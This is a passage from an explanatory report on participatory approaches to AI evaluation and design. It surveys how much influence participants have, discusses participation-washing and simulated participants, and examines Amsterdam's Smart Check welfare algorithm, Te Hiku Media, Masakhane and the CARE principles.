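A community can evaluate the wrong thing even when its criteria are excellent. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that an organisation first describe where and how people will use a system. The people who will use it, be responsible for it or be affected by it say what worries them. A team turns each worry into a named, defined property, then lists the evidence that would show it. The resulting "Context Brief" also records which questions can be answered by testing the model and which require observing people as they use it.

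Their example is a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants. One worry is whether the software will save staff time or create more work. This worry becomes the property "productivity", which the company might measure by the hours staff spend on each vacancy, including time spent correcting the software. Testing the model alone would also miss how the ranking affects people. A tired recruiter may read the first ten applications carefully and skim the rest, so a small error in the ranking could decide who gets an interview.

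The proposal is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI, and three of the four worries in its example concern the company's own staff. The fourth is about who benefits from the system and who takes on new risks, but it is labelled "fairness and equity", which is vaguer. Rejected applicants would need to help define that property, or the company could end up with the same vague term it started with. Holmes and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and have not tested whether a Context Brief leads to better decisions.

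*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how using an AI system changes what people can do over time. For the tenants in the first example, that might mean checking after a year whether they deal with arrears sooner. Such a study would be slow, and the chatbot would probably change before the study ended.

### Cost, disagreement and comparison

People's time is the main resource these methods require. Each community scorer took less than three and a half hours to train on one processor, but the organisation had first worked for months. The rubric study needed 27 participants for six objects, and Johnson and colleagues say their method could not cover the thousands of communities whose cultures a general-purpose image generator depicts. They suggest showing members a rubric written by AI and starting a fuller process only if members find serious errors. This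 would have saved effort on the saree, and members would have caught the error about the notetaker's screen. However, people correcting a draft may not think of what it leaves out. Developers could also get more use from a community's test by running it again on later versions of a model.

Evaluators could keep disagreement in the results. If 60% of community members accept a picture, a score of 0.6 is more informative than a pass. Coyne recommends this kind of score when the aim is to learn a community's standards. But someone deciding whether to show the picture still needs a cut-off. The score may also hide a minority who all object for the same reason, as might be the case with the red tape on the cane, so evaluators should report who objected as well as how many.

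Scores from different communities are hard to compare. In the rubric study, 12% of the saree pictures passed and none of the boat pictures did, but the saree list had 5 criteria and the boat list had 10. If a picture had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass a list of 5 about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a list of 10 about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Scores given by community leads are also hard to compare, because one lead's 4 may be another's 3. The shared procedure that Chouldechova and colleagues propose would let outsiders compare how carefully two communities made their tests, but it would not put the scores on one scale.

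It is safer to compare models on the same community's test. For instance, the researcher passed nine of the ten cane pictures from GPT Image-1 and none of the ten from Flux.1, another image generator. A buyer who serves one community needs only this kind of comparison, but a company that sells one model to everyone has to decide how to weigh a gain for one community against a loss for another, which it can't settle by averaging their scores.

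## How much influence do participants have in practice?

In most published AI projects described as participatory, participants influenced little beyond what users saw on the screen. Newer surveys, which also cover projects outside research papers, find that participants often have a say in which problem a project tackles. Very few projects of any kind let participants decide how the model works.

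### Eighty research projects

Delgado and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched a large archive of computing research and the leading AI conferences, and kept 80 papers that described both an AI system and the participatory methods used to design it. Two researchers then coded each paper for why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and what they did. The two discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

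| What participants could influence | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The model | 8 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

"The model" here includes the type of model, the information it uses, the objective it is optimised for and the cut-off used to turn a score into a decision.

The zero is limited evidence because, as Delgado and colleagues point out, these were AI projects from the start. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about an AI system. The eight for the model is stronger evidence, since selecting AI projects would not exclude those in which participants chose a cut-off.

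Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often based on what they presumed about people's backgrounds. Only six projects found participants through relationships with community groups, and only three kept community members involved throughout. Sixty-eight projects elicited preferences or values through methods such as interviews, surveys and role play, and 57 of those did so only once. (The 85% that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues quote for one-off involvement is the share of projects that used such methods at all.) No project asked people early on how the participation should work.

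It is reasonable to leave some technical choices to engineers. Few patients have a view on the architecture of a neural network, and they may be happy not to decide it. But the cut-off in the earlier benefits example determines how many honest claimants face an investigation. If a team lets claimants redesign the warning letter but not change the cut-off, it keeps the most important value judgement for itself.

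Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of these papers' authors to an interview, and 12 accepted: seven academics, three people from industry, and one each from a non-profit and the public sector. Many felt torn between wanting to empower participants and having to work within the time and money they had. Often they could discuss only how an organisation would use AI, not whether it would. Delgado and colleagues did not interview the participants, who might have described the projects differently.

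### Why the newer surveys look more encouraging

Magana Arango and Shilton (2025), in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, searched Google and YouTube as well as research papers, in English and Spanish. The 95 projects they reviewed include government consultations and grassroots work on translation for African languages. They found examples of participation at nearly every stage of development. Supporters of the Pittsburgh food charity helped to choose the models that ranked recipients. In another project, clinicians checked how well a model recognised known cases of sepsis, and the developers tuned it in response.

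These examples show what is possible but not how common it is. Magana Arango and Shilton wanted variety, so they stopped collecting projects when further ones no longer added a new region, theory or method. Most of the project teams also described their own work as participatory.

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) built a public atlas of 131 projects, drawing partly on those 95. To qualify, a project needed public documents describing a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions. Ordinary user testing did not count. Mushkani recorded participation in formulating the problem for 85 projects, in governance for 72 and in evaluation for 57, but in training the model for only 16 and in developing it for 9.

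| | 80 research papers | 131 projects in the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | 10% (scope and purpose) | 65% (formulating the problem) |
| The model itself | 10% | 12% (training), 7% (development) |

The two surveys have roughly similar results for participants' influence on the model, but very different results for their influence on its purpose. The surveys cover different things, so this difference doesn't show that participants gained power between 2023 and 2026. Delgado and colleagues studied papers about building systems, while the atlas also includes public registers of government algorithms, oversight schemes and 39 community-led projects. Mushkani also left out projects with no documented influence, and including them would have lowered the atlas's figures. The categories don't quite match either. A single workshop on what users need might count as formulating the problem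 in the atlas, but as a one-off consultation in Delgado and colleagues' survey.

Much of the evidence in the atlas also comes from the organisers' own accounts. Mushkani checked sources and graded the evidence, but a well-documented workshop may still have changed nothing. The atlas therefore lets outsiders attach objections if they think a project overstates its participants' influence. Mushkani warns against treating the atlas as a census. Its data also partly overlap with those on the 95 projects, so any agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

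Together, the surveys suggest that participants have most say at the beginning and end of a project and least in the middle. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes the same pattern in several case studies. Users helped identify problems and design interfaces, but in the manufacturing case "the technical AI methods were chosen solely by the researchers." Education was a partial exception, because students' annotations directly shaped how a model was specialised.

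### Participation-washing

Participation-washing is the dishonest use of apparent participation to win approval for decisions that participants could not change. Participants can also have limited influence without any dishonesty. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers about participation-washing, pointing to its history in other fields. International development agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require a public workshop before they approve a building project, and experts can hold the workshop, get their permit and ignore what residents said.

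Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation in machine learning:

- **Participation as work.** People produce or correct the data that a system depends on, for example by labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They often do so without pay, and without having agreed to it.
- **Participation as consultation.** Designers ask people for their views in a short project, such as a workshop, and have no continuing commitment to them.
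- **Participation as justice.** Designers and communities form a long-term partnership that benefits both and gives communities real influence over the design.

None of these is participation-washing in itself. Paying people to label images, for example, becomes participation-washing when a company describes the work as giving communities a voice. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, pay for the work, and design each consultation for its setting. They doubt that companies can manage participation as justice at all. Software companies make money by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but a partnership takes new effort in each place. A firm might consult residents of one city thoroughly and then sell the resulting product in fifty others.

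One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. The researchers reply that a little participation can be worse than none if it exploits people or replaces something more serious. Both could be right about the same session, which may well fix a confusing screen but does harm if the organisation later cites it as the community's consent. Participants can protect themselves to some extent by asking beforehand which decisions are still open.

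### Deadlines, targets, secrecy and convenience

Many people who run participatory projects would like to share more power than they do, so bad faith at most partly explains why they don't. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied participation inside commercial AI labs. The longer version, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute under the same title (2023), gives the sample as nine practitioners and three outside experts. Most had come forward because the subject interested them, yet few could describe participatory work at their own companies. Groves and colleagues think the most likely reason is that little was being done. Anthropic and OpenAI have since run the public exercises described earlier, so the labs may now do more participatory work.

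Time is the most obvious constraint. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations about putting responsible AI values into practice. Some teams had only a month or two, so they started with privacy, for which they already had procedures, and left less familiar values for later. One content designer described asking colleagues, a month before publication, for the "bare minimum" the principles required. The academics whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had to fit their projects around semesters, grants and the pressure to publish, and a community partner could be left without support when the money ran out.

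Performance targets also limit participants' influence. An interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that these targets "come from the top of the organization", and that getting participants' interests included in them meant fighting with management. In Groves and colleagues' study, one practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is the clearest case of participation-washing in any of these studies, but it rests on the recollection of one person, who also supplied several of the study's other harsh quotations.

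Staff may be unable to act on what participants tell them, even when they want to. An engineer told Varanasi and Goyal that others had settled the ethics of a project before the engineer began work on it. A team working on street lighting wanted its model to prioritize areas with more crime, for safety. The client replied that vandals would only break the lights, the request went into a backlog, and the team gave up. Varanasi and Goyal were not studying outside participants, but practitioners who cannot act on their own values are in a poor position to promise that they will act on residents' values.

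Secrecy makes these problems harder to see. Groves and colleagues heard that labs may treat the details of their participatory methods as intellectual property, and that staff worry about how any publicity will be received. As a result, outsiders cannot check what participants changed, and other companies cannot learn from failed attempts.

Who takes part often depends on convenience. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. Researchers usually initiated recruitment themselves, mostly through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. There were practical reasons for this. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a successful collaboration. Another had left out a group of affected people because the approvals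 and other arrangements might have added years to the study. Kim and colleagues also cite interviews in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive.

Recruiting through contacts is sometimes a reasonable choice, because a non-profit that people already trust can reach members who wouldn't answer a stranger's email. But its members may differ from people outside it, and the organisation has its own priorities.

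Participants can also influence a design that nobody ends up using. Three of Kim and colleagues' five interviewees said that non-profits no longer used the tools the interviewees had built for them, either because researchers had moved to other universities or because the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. Some partners still gained funding, better data practices or credibility with governments. Counting only the tools in use would miss these benefits, but the benefits did not give partners influence over an AI system.

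### Stand-ins and simulated participants

Project teams often use proxies when the right participants are hard to reach. Delgado and colleagues found educators standing in for children, actors for patients, and a technology company's employees for customers from similar backgrounds. User experience specialists also acted as go-betweens, which kept some engineers away from participants, and one interviewee "hardly got to talk to them at all".

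A stand-in can help find problems. For example, a teacher may notice that a reading app confuses children who can't explain what is wrong. But she is a worse guide to what they want, because she is in charge of them and may prefer an app that keeps them quiet.

A statistical model can also stand in for a person, as the food charity's models did for its supporters, who had at least built and approved the models themselves. But a model records the priorities someone had on a particular day. An interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that people's priorities changed while they were still answering the questions, so modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target".

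Researchers can use language models to predict what people would say without consulting them. They give the model a description of a person, or that person's answers to earlier questions. A model that imitates a particular individual is called a digital twin. One public data set for building digital twins contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions.

The evidence from 2026 gives little support for replacing participants this way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) concludes that richer descriptions of people do not make a model faithful to them as individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) lists earlier comparisons of model and human answers, including one that found significant differences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work warning that models used in place of people can misrepresent identity groups and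 understate the differences within them.

A simulation can be wrong in these ways and still look accurate. Suppose 80 of a clinic's 100 patients want reminders by text, and the other 20, many of whom have poor sight, want a phone call. A model that answers "text" for everyone is right for 80% of patients but wrong for the 20 the clinic most needed to ask. A model may also give practitioners' priorities in place of the public's, as Yamani and colleagues' results suggested.

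Simulated answers could still save some interviewing when only an average is needed. Researchers can question a small sample of real people, measure the model's error and correct for it. For example, if the model predicts that 60% of 200 residents approve of a plan and only 50% do, its prediction is 10 points too high. A prediction of 65% for the whole city then becomes 55%. This works only if the 200 are representative of the city, and it doesn't make any one person's simulated answer more accurate.

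Better models may narrow these gaps, but even a perfect simulation could replace participation only as a source of knowledge. The arguments from power, legitimacy and respect require people to take part themselves. A digital twin has no stake in the decision, and correctly predicting what a claimant would have said does not give her a hearing.

### More trustworthy or only more trusted?

Magana Arango and Shilton examined their 95 projects partly to learn how participation relates to both people's trust in a system and its trustworthiness. They considered how each task that developers can share with participants might affect both. For example, people who help choose training data learn what the data leaves out, which could affect how much they trust the system. They can also tell developers that a data set doesn't suit the setting, which could improve the system.

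Magana Arango and Shilton conclude that participation takes a lot of resources for the trust it builds. The few people who take part may come to trust a system because they understand it, but that trust may reach the wider public only indirectly. They consider it more important that participants can tell developers what would be safe, useful and acceptable, though developers then have to act on it. In 2023, for instance, the US government invited security experts and others to look for faults in large language models at a hacking conference. The testers learned something about the models by finding faults, but the models became more trustworthy only if their makers fixed those faults.

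The review describes the link between participation and trustworthiness as "complex and unproven". It did not measure anybody's trust or compare systems designed with and without participants. It also treats knowledge mainly as supporting trust, but people who learn how a system works may find good reasons to trust it less, as one volunteer at the food charity did.

A research director interviewed by Varanasi and Goyal saw a similar danger in work on explaining AI's decisions. The director worried that companies would tell people "why you should trust our software" instead of showing that it was trustworthy. Companies could use participation in the same way. A survey of how much people trust the software would not reveal this, so an outsider needs to know what the company changed after hearing from participants.

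Few projects publish enough to show how much influence participants had. Magana Arango and Shilton call for fuller reports on how people took part, how much power they had and which design decisions they shared. Mushkani wants each record to name the decisions that participants influenced and explain how their input reached them. Such records also need to stay available. Between their searches in 2023 and 2024, Magana Arango and Shilton found that information about projects in several countries, including Colombia's AI policy website, had disappeared after changes of government.

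## What happens when a community rejects a system or builds its own?

A community that can only give advice may change a system's details but be unable to stop it. That happened in Amsterdam, where a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city in March 2022 to abandon software that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city dropped some of the data it had planned to use, tried the software on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned it for other reasons. Communities that build their own systems, such as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, can refuse a proposed use of their data, but they rely on money, chips and software that others control.

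### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her money may be delayed while they do. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

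Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The city itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

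Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together. The MIT Technology Review story, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much have to pay it back, so catching a mistake early can spare them a debt.

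Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affected a score. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

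Training the model on 3,400 past investigations caused two problems. The city admitted that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city took nearly every precaution the frameworks recommend. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from relying too heavily on the model. The software could not reject anyone. An enforcement officer checked each flag, a second officer investigated, and a third employee made the decision. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

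### The Participation Council's objection

The city also consulted the Participation Council, which advised it on welfare. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that governed the council, allowed it up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for clients speaking for themselves, and the rest were for organisations that represented them. Members could advise on any part of welfare policy, whether or not they were asked. The city's executive had to weigh their advice but did not have to follow it.

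City employees presented the plan in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. Partly because of what they heard, they reduced the number of variables and removed age and other variables that might introduce bias. Participants in most published projects never get real changes to the model like these. But the members mainly objected to the whole idea. They wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and took no further part.

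The council called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent, and the city would have to score the other 1,552 people to find them. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common, and that caseworkers were already screening everyone. Even if both points are true, it may still be wrong to profile people who are asking for help.

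Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union for people on benefits, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct. Advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned that benefits had not kept up with prices, that recipients had to document every change in their lives, and that officials distrusted them, none of which a different choice of variables could have fixed.

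Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He says there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable so soon after the last one. Benefit claimants were also warier of AI than other people in the surveys by Dong and colleagues. Still, the council had 15 seats in a city with about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have accepted the software if it meant fewer investigations.

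### Which bias to remove

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts checked the model for bias. They had it score recent applications and asked experts to review the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of the first model's results. A "wrong" flag is one on an application that did not need investigating.

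| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. As in the earlier example of a city with irregular workers, the measures conflict because the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating. Judging by the figures in the table, that share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they can't be generalized to all applicants.

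Officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the fourth because they considered it more about efficiency than harm. The choice is defensible, but even if the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have had about a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

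By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city would cancel the project if the team could not fix these disparities, and the team knew this, so it reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between needing investigation and the characteristics that correlated with a non-Western nationality.

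In tests, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model might now be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women. He thought they could keep dividing people into smaller groups indefinitely without being sure they had found every bias.

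### The pilot

Smart Check began to affect real applicants in 2023, in a pilot that ran from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model labelled every incoming application, so no one could apply without being assessed by the software. It processed nearly 1,600 applications, and an enforcement officer checked each label.

The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than before. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

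| | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men (by 14%) and non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men, with almost no gap by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The model was trained on data in which most cases needed investigating, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants and produced too many flags. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, and dividing those people into groups made the numbers smaller still.

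Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city replied that its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Parenthood had been one of the risk factors in the old Fraud Scorecard, so there was reason to check.

The public knows all this because the city allowed more scrutiny than most governments have. When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents in 2023, officials handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it their tests, and it ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The journalists had to trust these figures, and officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

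### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for welfare, told Amsterdam's elected council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but it had no exact figure because existing staff did much of the work.

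The published reasons for stopping did not include the Participation Council's objection. Twenty months earlier, the council had asked the city to stop, but the city went on to correct the model, announce it and use it on the public. The objection may have made the project harder to defend politically, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check despite the council's continued opposition.

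The city had a way to stop the project, but only if the model failed the city's own tests. The bias tests, the explainable model and the human checks could show whether Smart Check was a good system of its kind. An impact assessment can raise the question of whether to build a system at all, but the people answering it worked for or advised the organisation that wanted the system. The recipients had clearly said no to that question, and nothing in the process required the city to act on their answer. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had continued with "fundamentally a bad idea" after using every tool in the responsible-AI kit.

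Applicants are not necessarily better off now. The city has gone back to caseworkers, and its own analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. Nobody can say which was worse, because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so there are no parallel results to compare. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

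The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council that appears to date from 2024, describes the city's existing safeguards. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. These precautions are sensible, but Smart Check was biased even though it did not use nationality. The city also says it has tried for years to base its welfare policy on trust, and that national law limits this by requiring municipalities to punish people.

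Bodaar, the policy adviser, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Other Dutch agencies have not reached the same conclusion. The NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (February 2026) described automated risk selection as essential for public service providers, but added that it requires care.

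### How the city remembers the council's advice

In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents Smart Check to its staff as an example of good practice. According to the guidelines, the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", which the city eventually discontinued. They do not mention that the council had asked the city to discontinue it. A civil servant who read them could easily conclude that the members had helped to improve a project they supported. The register entry is also misleading, because it lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims from before the pilot that the model is more accurate than staff and treats most groups more equally.

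This is close to participation-washing, though there is no sign that anyone intended it. The same guidelines advise staff to explain clearly when a decision goes against what citizens said.

The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, two months after the pilot ended. The official reason was that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), and nothing in the decision connects the abolition with Smart Check. For the next year the city consulted client organisations directly. It then created a smaller Advisory Council, which has 6 to 12 members and again can only advise (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025). Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, officially to give other people a turn. That is a normal reason for term limits, but it also means that nobody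 on the new council will have attended the meetings about Smart Check.

### Should affected people be able to refuse?

Amsterdam is not unusual in this respect, since none of the 80 research projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI. If the council had had a right to refuse, its letter would have forced the city to persuade the members or give up, instead of weighing their advice and carrying on.

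The case for such a right is strongest for systems like Smart Check. People who need welfare cannot take their application to another city, and being wrongly flagged can cost them rent money. They also bear most of the risk, while much of the expected saving goes to the public budget.

But a veto can also block good systems. If Smart Check had worked as intended, fewer people would have faced a needless home visit, and a veto in 2022 would have prevented that by leaving caseworkers to choose whom to investigate. It would also have let a body of at most 15 people appointed by the city's executive overrule an elected government. Taxpayers also have some claim to a say in how the city checks applications.

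Himmelreich would prefer elected councillors to decide, but in Amsterdam they did not decide either. The city told them about the pilot in March 2023, the month it had planned to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thought the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, which cannot be "put into a checkbox". If councillors had voted publicly in 2021, with the Participation Council's advice in front of them, recipients would still have had no veto, but somebody would have had to answer the objection before the city spent most of the money.

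Refusal also works better when people can propose something else. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system would have used much of the same data, and recipients might have welcomed it. The council could have suggested it, but the city had asked only about Smart Check.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech recognition

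People who hold the data and build the system do not need anyone's permission to refuse. Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to local iwi (Māori tribes). It had decades of recordings of native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing them by hand was slow, and companies had not built speech recognition for te reo.

In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which community groups read phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech with matching text. The first model Te Hiku trained on these recordings transcribed about 86% of words correctly, and a later one reached 92%. The broadcaster has used the technology for its archive and for pronunciation tools for learners.

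The speakers gave their recordings to an organisation they knew, for a purpose they shared. To keep to that purpose, Te Hiku wrote its own data licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the recordings' guardian and does not claim to own them. Anyone else who wants to use them must ask, respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori. When an American data company offered to pay people by the hour for recordings of te reo, Te Hiku turned it down because its leaders did not want outside firms to sell the language back to its speakers.

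Te Hiku's leaders thought that the companies with the most computing power would gain the most from an open-source licence, which is normally considered generous because it lets anyone use the data. The drawback of not using one is that well-meaning researchers also have to ask for permission, and some will choose another language instead.

Te Hiku can refuse to take part in someone else's model, but its licence cannot stop a company from building one with other data. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI listed 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times as much as the competition had produced, though the software that sorted the audio by language may have mislabelled some of it. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori, but their licence did not apply because OpenAI had not used their collection.

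### Masakhane and African languages

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a volunteer network of researchers working on African languages. Most language technology did not support these languages, partly because little digital text was available to train on and partly because few researchers in the field spoke them. People could join the network without formal training. Some translated or checked text, others trained models, and many learned to do both.

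In 2020 members published machine-translation results for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. The next year they released a data set in ten languages for teaching software to recognise the names of people, places and organisations, and they later extended it to 20 languages. Such data can be used to evaluate models as well as build them, so a company that claims its model works in Hausa or Yoruba can now test it on data that speakers of those languages helped to create.

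Unlike Te Hiku, Masakhane mostly published its work for anyone to use. Openness suited a network spread across a continent, whose members needed to build on one another's results, but it also let large companies use the data on the same terms as a student in Kampala. Researchers and lawyers at the University of Pretoria have since drafted a licence that gives users in Africa more generous terms and requires users in rich countries to give something back.

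A community that wants control over its own words will sometimes have to accept that other people control theirs, as the network's own experience shows. Much of its early translation work used a large collection of texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had published in hundreds of languages. The organisation's terms turned out not to allow this use, and it refused permission when researchers asked.

### The CARE principles

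The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data in 2019. The name stands for four ideas:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how this supports the people it came from.
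- **Ethics:** the people's rights and well-being should come first at every stage, including later uses.

CARE was a response to the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not address who should decide whether to share it. An archive can follow both, for example by listing a recording in a public catalogue but releasing it only with an iwi's consent.

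Like the lists of principles in the frameworks, CARE leaves a lot undefined, and an organisation can endorse it without changing much. Unlike them, it assigns a decision to somebody, in its second principle. If an iwi refuses a use of its recordings, a company that goes ahead has plainly broken that principle, whereas a company accused of unfairness can always dispute the definition of fairness. But CARE is not a law, so the iwi still needs a contract, a statute or physical control of the data to enforce its refusal.

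### What ownership costs

A community that owns a system has to keep paying for it every year. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku its main research grant, NZ$13 million over seven years, which runs out in 2026 or soon after. Much of Masakhane's early work relied on volunteers. In July 2025 Google announced $3 million for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the Masakhane network, to support data in more than 40 languages. Google will also benefit from better data in those languages.

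Technical dependence is harder to avoid. Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser with open-source software from Mozilla and its more accurate one with Nvidia's software and chips. Masakhane's best name-recognition models started from multilingual models that Google and Facebook had trained. Starting from an existing model saves a lot of computing, and a community can keep its own copy of a downloaded model. But its members had no say in the original training data, and they have to wait for someone else to release the next version.

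Ownership does not remove disagreement either. Te Hiku answers to iwi in the far north, but people all over New Zealand speak te reo, with regional differences in words and pronunciation. An iwi elsewhere might reasonably ask why a northern broadcaster should decide who can use a model of the language. Some speakers may also prefer a foreign company's free tool now to a Māori one that arrives later and does less. If many of them use the foreign tool, Te Hiku still controls its recordings but has less influence over the technology people use to speak and learn the language.

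## How could participation become a binding part of AI development?

The EU's AI Act, the main American risk framework and the leading international standards all allow organisations to consult the people their systems affect, but none requires it. A binding rule would have to specify which decisions those people can change, and give someone the power to delay projects whose developers ignore them. The most detailed proposals for doing this are still untested.

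### What the EU AI Act requires

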